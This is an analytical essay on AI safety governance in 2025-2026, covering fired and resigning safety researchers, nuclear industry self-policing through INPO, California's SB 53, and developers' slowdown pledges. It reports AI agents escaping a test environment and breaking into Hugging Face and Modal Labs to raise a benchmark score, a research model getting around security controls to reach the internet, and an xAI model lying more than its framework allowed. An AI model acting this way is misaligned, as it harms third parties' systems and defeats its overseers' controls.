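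The three denied wrongdoing in a four-page letter on 8 October. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied, "Talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that the company had given her the access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing any material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. All three also denied giving The Information, a technology news site, its story about the difficulty of monitoring Astra.

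Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Any developer has to protect secrets, and someone can care about safety and still mishandle a document. The reasons Korbak and Wang say they heard are quite different, which fits OpenAI's claim that it found several violations, but would also fit a company looking for grounds to dismiss people it no longer trusted. OpenAI had dismissed two other safety researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, was an ally of Sutskever. In both cases the company may have had good reason, but colleagues could see that people on the losing side of an internal dispute had lost their jobs.

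The effect on remaining staff depends only partly on who is right. The letter, addressed to OpenAI's safety and mission committees according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), contained a warning that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". Employees who don't know exactly what the three were fired for will probably avoid anything similar, including legitimate conversations with outside evaluators. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing what staff may share with METR, without discussing the three cases.

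### Two resignations and what they can prove

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, a month before the letter. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so his resignation did not shrink Anthropic's safety team. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought researchers saw the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

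Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but he stayed at the company. Other current employees also endorsed the warning, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, considers this support from current staff new. Acting in numbers can protect people who defend a norm as well as those who break it, because each employee who speaks makes the next one less conspicuous. Anthropic's staff could evidently criticize the industry with fairly minor consequences, but objecting to a particular launch is harder.

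Robinson resigned from OpenAI after leading the writing of safety reports for 12 launches. He thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures", and wanted the company to work with the rigor of a nuclear plant. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. The reports Robinson worked on had grown longer and more detailed in 2025 and 2026, so his criticism is another reason not to judge how careful a company is by its documents.

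Peter Salib, a law professor, argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) that the departures from OpenAI that spring were themselves a warning sign. He reasoned that OpenAI offered people who take AI risk seriously the best models to study, ample resources and a good position from which to warn the world, so they would leave only if the company had clearly stopped supporting safety work. He considered whether the Superalignment team had become obsolete, but pointed out that in that case Sutskever and Leike could have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable.

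The argument is a good reply to the claim that the two men were protecting their careers, but it overstates what they gave up. Leike moved to Anthropic, which also had advanced models and a large safety team. His move shows that he preferred Anthropic to OpenAI, and it took his expertise to a competitor, not out of the industry. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that Altman gave the New Yorker a milder explanation, which is that his "vibes" are a poor match for much of traditional AI safety. This mismatch is an example of what Oliver calls social fragmentation.

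Departures also get more news coverage than hires. Scandinaro came to OpenAI from Anthropic in February 2026, but few people would weigh that hire against the departures. People outside safety teams leave too. In August, OpenAI's heads of safety and ethics and its chief futurist had recently left or announced that they were leaving, but so had its chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributes the changes mainly to business strategy. Showing that OpenAI was losing its safety staff in particular would require comparing their rate of departure with everyone else's.

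The only public headcount figure seems to be an old one from Fortune (2024), which reported that by that August about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months. That is far too many to be normal turnover, but the figure doesn't show how large the safety staff was afterwards because it leaves out new hires. Even if OpenAI had replaced everyone who left, about half the group would have been new.

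Figures on computing power are no better. The monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 has a 20% overhead, so the company may now use far more computing power for safety than it ever gave Superalignment. But this monitoring is for today's models, while Superalignment was meant to find ways to control much more capable ones. No developer appears to publish yearly figures, with fixed definitions, for the share of its computing power that goes to each kind of safety work, the number of its safety staff and how long they have worked there. Such figures could settle much of the argument.

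### Leaving or staying

On the day the three dismissed employees published their letter, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier developers. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he admits that he spent years playing down colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe" to continue the work he loved. People who think that staying in an interesting, well-paid job is also the best way to make AI safer could be deceiving themselves in the same way. A company can also point to its safety staff as proof of its caution while ignoring their advice, as OpenAI did with Superalignment if Kahn's sources are right.

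The advantages that Salib describes OpenAI offering in 2024 are also reasons to stay. Insiders can study unreleased models and may be the first to see a danger. If the most worried employees leave, those who remain will on average be less inclined to object, and anyone who still does will have fewer allies. In a threshold model, a few resignations could therefore silence several people who never meant to leave. Staff can also act together from inside, as employees of AI companies did in July 2026 when they signed a statement supporting a slowdown.

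Whether an employee should stay depends largely on whether they can still change decisions. Hubinger can say publicly that Anthropic has no plan for making superintelligence safe and keep his job. That is a reason to stay there, though it doesn't prove that anyone acts on what he says. At OpenAI, the October dismissals weakened the case for staying, whatever their cause. Employees also have more influence when many act together. In November 2023, a revolt by most of OpenAI's staff helped bring Altman back within days, while safety researchers who resigned one at a time in 2024 do not appear to have won back any of the missing computing power.

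Some safety researchers leave AI companies and continue the work elsewhere. Joe Benton quit Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an outside evaluator. He wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. METR's staff can criticize a developer without risking a job there, but they can examine only what the developer lets them see. The three dismissed employees feared that OpenAI would use their firing to justify giving METR less access.

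## Mutual policing among nuclear plant operators

American nuclear plant operators give their inspectors far more access than AI developers give METR. The inspectors, many of them from other companies, spend two weeks inside each plant, and chief executives from across the industry then hear the plant's grade. The scheme is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant takes part.

### Why the operators organized

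In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Until then utilities had paid little attention to how others ran their plants. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drew on well over a hundred interviews to describe the industry before and after the accident. Officials told him that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself".

The accident threatened companies that had no connection with Three Mile Island, because the public and the government were unlikely to distinguish between operators. A second accident anywhere might close every plant. That October a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, alongside stricter federal ones. Two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of their chief executives.

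Sharing the consequences of an accident does not by itself make a company careful. Suppose 26 utilities would each lose $1 billion if an accident closed the industry, and one of them could spend $5 million to cut its own chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. That utility would save only $1 million on average, so it would rather not pay, but the 26 together would save $26 million. The other 25 therefore have a strong reason to make it pay, and INPO gave them a way to do so.

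### Inspections, grades and insurance

The fullest official description of INPO's methods is in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The commission wanted something similar for offshore drilling. INPO then covered 104 reactors at 66 sites and inspected each site every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third were specialists who joined for a single inspection and could not come from the company under review. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took another week or two to write up and discuss its findings. It watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, training and how staff dealt with mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want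 plants to aim merely at ticking boxes.

The plant then had to say in writing how it would fix each problem. INPO passed useful lessons to other operators without naming the site. Only the utility's chief executive and the site's managers received the full assessment, though INPO told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, about any serious problems it found.

Each site also received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and revealed all the grades. About 40% of sites had a 1, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain the grade to the others on the spot, and they might offer to lend staff. At the dinner for everyone attending the conference, INPO announced only the plants with a 1. A former chief nuclear officer compared that grade to an Academy Award.

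Plant owners faced financial pressure as well as embarrassment. They insure their sites through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. NEIL charged less for plants with good grades. It also required owners to belong to INPO or show that they had arranged equivalent oversight, and no owner had ever tried the alternative. The federal Price-Anderson Act also requires every operator to contribute after a major accident at any plant if the damage exceeds the private insurance, as Reddy explains in an essay on AI liability. A careful utility would therefore help pay for a careless one's accident even if its own reactors kept running.

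Confidentiality probably makes operators more open with inspectors, but it prevents the public from checking the results. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, has complained that some inspections lacked rigor and questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's most famous success began with more than two years of failure at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found declining standards there, and a year later they gave the plant the lowest grade. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chief executive, sent a team back to check on progress and met the company's leaders privately. The NRC complained too, and its chairman met the chief executive in November 1986. By then INPO had raised the grade to a 4. Pate later described these events in a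 letter to a committee of the company's board, and a Philadelphia Electric executive forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

On 24 March 1987 the NRC's regional office learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). A week later the agency ordered the plant to shut down. Pate's letter identifies the informants as General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to make its operators more professional. They had first told the utility's managers, without success. Witnesses in the utility's internal investigation described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everybody there was asleep.

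Philadelphia Electric at first treated this as a problem with the plant's staff, but INPO thought the cause was at headquarters. In August 1987 Pate told the board's committee that the company's basic approach had not changed and that any improvements were unlikely to last. In January 1988 he wrote that the situation was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and that nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable for it. He asked the company to show the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the chairman of the NRC.

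Several top executives eventually lost their jobs, which the oil spill commission attributed largely to INPO's criticism. A March 1989 NRC memo, filed with Stello (1988), *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, records new managers from shift manager to chief executive, about half of them from outside. The NRC approved a restart that April. The shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

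The case shows INPO's strength less clearly than the industry's retelling suggests. The oil spill commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, but the NRC's documents and Pate's own letter trace it to the reports of sleeping operators. The commission also wrote that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, yet Peach Bottom received a 5 after its December 1985 inspection and kept operating. INPO identified the problem early but could not make the company act. INPO's judgement carried much more weight after the NRC closed the plant, because the company needed permission to reopen and INPO was telling the company's board, insurer and regulator that the recovery plan would fail. The NRC reached a similar view on its own, and its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) also faulted corporate management.

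### How much safer the plants became

In the 1980s a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010 the average reactor had none, INPO's chief executive, Jim Ellis, told the oil spill commission (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear the example for safety culture*). An automatic shutdown protects the reactor, but it usually means that equipment or an operator has failed. Workers' routine exposure to radiation fell to a sixth of its earlier level. Plants also raised their output from 63% of the maximum to 91%, so the same reactor made 44% more electricity.

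Ellis had an interest in making INPO look good, but the changes are too large for favorable presentation to explain. Their effect on the risk of a catastrophe is harder to judge, because severe accidents are so rare that decades without one are weak evidence about their probability, as NASA found with Challenger. Fewer shutdowns and lower exposure show that plants were running more smoothly, which should make an accident less likely, but these figures don't measure by how much.

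INPO's contribution is also hard to separate from the regulator's. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island as INPO began its inspections, and both covered every plant, so no group of reactors had one without the other. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, a paper from Virginia Tech, credits the NRC's reforms of 1979 to 1985 with helping to make the industry relatively safe. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits tougher federal enforcement and protesters who learned enough engineering to challenge the plants. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), however, reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modeled INPO's effects in 1998 and found that its work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's reviews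 are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

INPO probably contributed the expertise to notice a badly run plant, and the NRC the power to close it. The oil spill commission found some conspicuous failures among industries that policed themselves without a strong regulator. In 2004 the US securities regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. Its chairman ended the program during the 2008 financial crisis, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities, some of which also ran nuclear plants, avoided federal rules on toxic coal ash by adopting a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

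### Whether AI developers have the same supports

Four conditions helped INPO's norms hold: a shared fate, a regulator that could punish operators, little competition for customers, and a small number of known members. AI developers are clearly also few and known, but the other three conditions are partial or missing.

AI companies' fates are linked more loosely than those of nuclear operators. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026), Bhardwaj calls the largest AI firms "hostages of one another" and recommends the nuclear industry's example. But Bhardwaj partly means that one reckless firm may compel the others to be reckless too. A careless nuclear operator only endangered other operators' business, so they wanted it to improve. An AI accident can even help competitors if customers blame only the company responsible. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the main change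 in safety rules was at OpenAI.

A much larger accident could still turn the public against the whole industry. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. If companies and governments continued as they were, the experts gave competition between developers or states an average 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These estimates are opinions rather than measured frequencies, but if they are even roughly right, AI developers already have a collective interest in restraining the least careful among them. They haven't yet had an accident that makes this as obvious to them as Three Mile Island made it to the utilities.

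Developers also lack a regulator like the NRC. A reactor needs a federal license, and its owner cannot sell electricity from it after a shutdown order. The United States has no equivalent license for frontier models. An AI version of INPO could inspect a developer and condemn what it found, but if the developer ignored it, as Philadelphia Electric did in 1986, no agency would have the NRC's power to step in.

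Competition is probably the largest difference between nuclear operators and AI developers. Utilities in the 1980s mostly sold power in their own territories, so Philadelphia Electric could close Peach Bottom for two years, buy electricity elsewhere and keep its customers. A frontier developer that withdrew its main model for two years would lose most of its business. Utilities could share what they learned with neighbors that were not rivals, whereas an AI developer's test results and safeguards may reveal how its models work. Safety also saved money more directly in nuclear power. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Delaying an AI release brings no comparable saving.

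Competition law adds to the difficulty. Felstead lists forms of cooperation that resemble INPO's work, including joint testing and sharing reports of accidents and near misses. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share some safety information in March 2025 but have published few details. An agreement to pause development would be riskier, since a court might see it as rivals restricting output. INPO-style inspections would be easier to defend, unless the inspectors tried to keep a member's product off the market.

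Mutual inspection is practical because there are few frontier developers. The Forum had six members when Felstead wrote, compared with INPO's 26 utilities. But xAI and the leading Chinese developers were not members, and a careless outsider can endanger everyone. INPO also inspects fixed sites with a few familiar designs, so it can wait two years between visits. A frontier developer may release several models in that time, and experts still disagree about which tests would show that a model is safe.

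INPO now faces a version of this problem. Dozens of companies, many of them Silicon Valley startups, want to build new kinds of reactor. Camacho reports that only one of the nine in a federal pilot program had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Some may join later, since most are years from producing electricity, and INPO was talking to many others. But an adviser to one startup, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the company knew what oversight the NRC would require. Meanwhile, the NRC planned fewer inspections, which Nieh justified by citing the industry's strong safety culture. In Oliver's terms, the newcomers bring social fragmentation, since they did not live through the accident that persuaded the older companies to cooperate. If the industry and the NRC each rely on the other to do the checking, both could do less of it, weakening a practice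 that has lasted more than forty years.

### Proposals to copy INPO

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power for bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. They think voluntary initiatives can make good use of the companies' expertise, and they make recommendations to national regulators as well as to the industry.

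*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes that a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual like NEIL, cover a few major AI developers for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Insurance can make a company less careful because someone else pays for the damage, so it improves safety only if the insurer's monitoring more than makes up for this. Insurers that compete for customers may instead charge too little and ask few questions. Trout expects that governments would have to make the insurance compulsory, because developers are unlikely to create it unprompted. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research.

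A jointly owned insurer would create some of the shared fate that AI developers lack. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google owned one together, an accident at one company would cost the other two money, so each would have a reason to ask how the others test their models. The insurer would do less to counter competitive pressure, because a developer might still accept higher premiums to launch earlier, unless the insurer could refuse coverage and the law barred uninsured developers from operating.

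Other authors doubt that the AI industry can police itself. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, argues for public oversight in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (September 2026). *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI systems while they are in use and rates self-regulation the weakest. Several technical checks need a trusted third party to confirm the results, which companies that only check themselves cannot provide. But the paper deliberately leaves out industry groups that set up independent auditors or accredited laboratories, and accepts that these could do better. The objection is therefore stronger against the AI industry's present arrangements than against a body with INPO's staff and access.

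Such a body would also have to decide how much to publish. INPO keeps its grades secret, but outside critics of AI developers depend on system cards and other public documents. If developers shared their frankest assessments only with each other, rivals might learn more about their failings while everyone else learned less. That would be reasonable only if a regulator could see the assessments and act on them.

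## California's safety law and the slowdown pledges of 2026

California officials now have a small part of that role. Since 1 January 2026, a state law called SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can also sue a developer that breaks its own published safety policy, though the law leaves the content of that policy almost entirely to the company. Later in 2026, months after Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, some developers did more than the law required and paused or delayed the training of their most capable models.

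### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025. In its opening findings (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the legislature called frontier safety frameworks "an industry best practice" that the major developers had established voluntarily, but said that not all developers reported enough to protect the public. The law therefore made an existing practice compulsory, partly because some companies followed it poorly.

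The main duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, outside assessment and the risks of using a model internally. The law sets no capability threshold itself and does not require a promise to pause, so a framework that clearly described a weak approach would probably comply.

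A developer must also publish a report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A system card can serve as the report, but a large developer must include its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role outsiders played. This rule closes some of the gaps that companies used in 2025. A company can no longer delay its report by calling a public version a preview, as Google did, because a model counts as deployed once third parties can use it. It also can't skip the report on the grounds that its other models are better, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, because California defines a frontier model by a fixed amount of computing. But this creates another gap, because a developer that learns to build a dangerous model with less computing doesn't have to report on it. The state's technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the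 definition.

SB 53 also rules out one version of the marginal-risk argument. A developer may disregard dangerous information only if the public can already find it in a source other than a general-purpose AI model. If a rival's chatbot gives out the same instructions for making a weapon, the developer's duties do not change.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the company's own framework or a materially misleading statement about compliance. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), more than 80,000 times the maximum penalty for a single violation. A fine of this size will hardly deter a frontier developer, though a lawsuit could also bring bad publicity and force the company to hand over internal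 documents.

SB 53 gives special protection to employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation or a substantial danger to public safety to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the person who made the report every month what they have done about it. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments that narrowed who is protected. Other employees have only California's general whistleblower law. The list of recipients also leaves out journalists and outside evaluators such as METR, so SB 53 would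 not obviously protect someone whose employer objected to what they told METR, as Korbak says OpenAI did.

### Whether a developer may still lower its own standard

California's law lets a developer weaken its own safety framework, but after a material change the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). No official has to approve the change. On a literal reading, a company could remove a threshold, release a model that the threshold would have stopped, and explain the removal a month later.

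SB 53 makes it riskier for a developer to leave a rule in place and stop following it. When xAI released a coding model that lied far more often than its framework allowed, it claimed an exception that the framework did not contain. A large developer that did this in California today would risk a lawsuit. The law therefore discourages developers from quietly ignoring their rules much more than it discourages them from openly revising them.

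SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate document to meet their legal duties and kept their better-known policies voluntary. Anthropic's promise to pause was in its voluntary policy, and the company withdrew the promise less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. If the promise had been in the legal document, the law would have changed almost nothing, because Anthropic would have had to publish its reasons within 30 days, which it did anyway.

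A defender could reply that SB 53 was never meant to set a standard. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. California's answer is to let companies design their own precautions, make them disclose the evidence, and use that evidence to write better laws later. This is a sensible plan if the evidence is good and somebody checks it. Singer and colleagues accept that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that it gets enough information about serious incidents.

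### New York and Europe

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California had meanwhile weakened its own bill after industry lobbying, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to drop the ban and bring the act close to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations, and creates an office to oversee developers. Like California's SB 53, it leaves developers to set their own thresholds. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

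The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it describes one way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show its compliance by other means. Developers that accept the safety chapter send their frameworks and reports on their riskiest models to the European Commission's AI Office. They agree to go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable under criteria they set in advance. They can revise those criteria, so Europe also allows a developer to lower its standard. But in Europe the Commission can demand information, test a model and require its withdrawal from the market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue.

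### From Mythos to the White House accord

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, and it let only a small group of partners use the model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the news prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. By late July, according to Fortune (2026), officials had spent two months restricting new models under few clear rules. Before either leading company slowed down voluntarily, the government had made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

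On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a way to pause AI development worldwide. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic argued that transparency laws, which it had supported, were no longer enough.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days.

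Later that month, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz emphasizes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown and were not asking for one yet. The think tank IFP later counted more than 1,300 signatures. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so the statement was less of a staff revolt than the protest against Project Maven. It suggests instead that employees and at least one employer wanted someone else to make a slowdown possible.

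Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training. The pause that OpenAI announced on 18 August lasted two weeks and covered only some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks following two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

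*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of four companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on Saturday 12 September. At 10 a.m. Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warning that rogue agents might be able to take over the entire internet in as little as six months. An hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30, and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

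Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, democratic governments would work with the industry to control the pace of development, and the United States would seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. The other three leaders made no comparable commitment that day, although Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards.

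OpenAI's second pause began eight days later, after a research model had got around its security controls and gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. This pause was broader than the one in August, but it too followed a failure at OpenAI itself.

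On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its deadlines became public only on 3 December, when Reuters reported them in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that missed a deadline would not be breaking the law.

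### OpenAI's request to California

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August it asked California to strengthen the law. The break-in at Hugging Face had shown how little the law required companies to report. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone is killed or injured. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The only other reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

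State officials said the break-in did not meet this threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said Governor Newsom should have signed his original bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for behavior that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI also asked for stronger protection against models that get around a company's internal controls.

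OpenAI probably made the request because its own position had changed. It had disclosed the break-in voluntarily and been criticized, while a competitor with a similar accident could lawfully have kept quiet. It was also introducing expensive monitoring that its competitors could do without. A stricter law would place some of the same burdens on them. Competition, which usually encourages companies to drop expensive safeguards, therefore gave OpenAI a reason to want its competitors to adopt them too.

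OpenAI may also have expected a stricter law whatever it did, and preferred to help write it. Its definition of a serious incident fits the Hugging Face case closely but would miss many others, such as one in which an agent damages a system without exposing secrets. Four weeks later, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

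### The pledges of 30 November

Anthropic made its most substantial pledge in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027 or later, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

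Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors without human guidance. If Anthropic finished such a model every three months, the wait would take up about 15% of the time between models. Research would slow by less than that, because staff could carry on with the previous model. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026), Amodei wants a legal limit of 60 to 90 days, which would take up between two-thirds and nearly all of the same three months.

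Amodei would also require by law some of what Anthropic does voluntarily. He proposes risk assessments, compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and evaluators inside the companies. A developer could not train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match. This closely resembles the rule Anthropic removed from its own policy in February, but it would also bind competitors.

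Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's proposals later the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. These limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each new threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. They wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same.

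OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N words, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". The score is easy to compute, and competitors could check it on the same text. But a model can become much better at hacking through practice or better tools without becoming better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity could miss the kind of ability that caused the July incident.

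Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that exceeded the limit. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but it has not yet promised to stop at any particular point.

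### Why developers could hold back again

The accidents seem to have been the main reason companies paused at first. OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's pause in the summer each followed an incident involving the company's own models, and neither company waited for rivals to stop too. In the two-company example, a developer that tests alone loses customers. After a break-in, carrying on is also risky, since a second one could bring lawsuits, angry customers and tighter government control. The evidence was also much clearer than the biological tests that had left Anthropic in its "zone of ambiguity", because nobody had to interpret a threshold to see that an AI system had entered another company's computers.

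The statements of 12 September made caution easier to defend, because an executive who wanted to slow down could now tell investors that the main competitors agreed. In Granovetter's terms, each leader who spoke made it easier for the next to speak. Still, endorsing an essay takes little effort, and each company would need evidence of what the others were doing before it could rely on their statements. The embedded evaluators could supply some of that evidence if they were free to report what they found.

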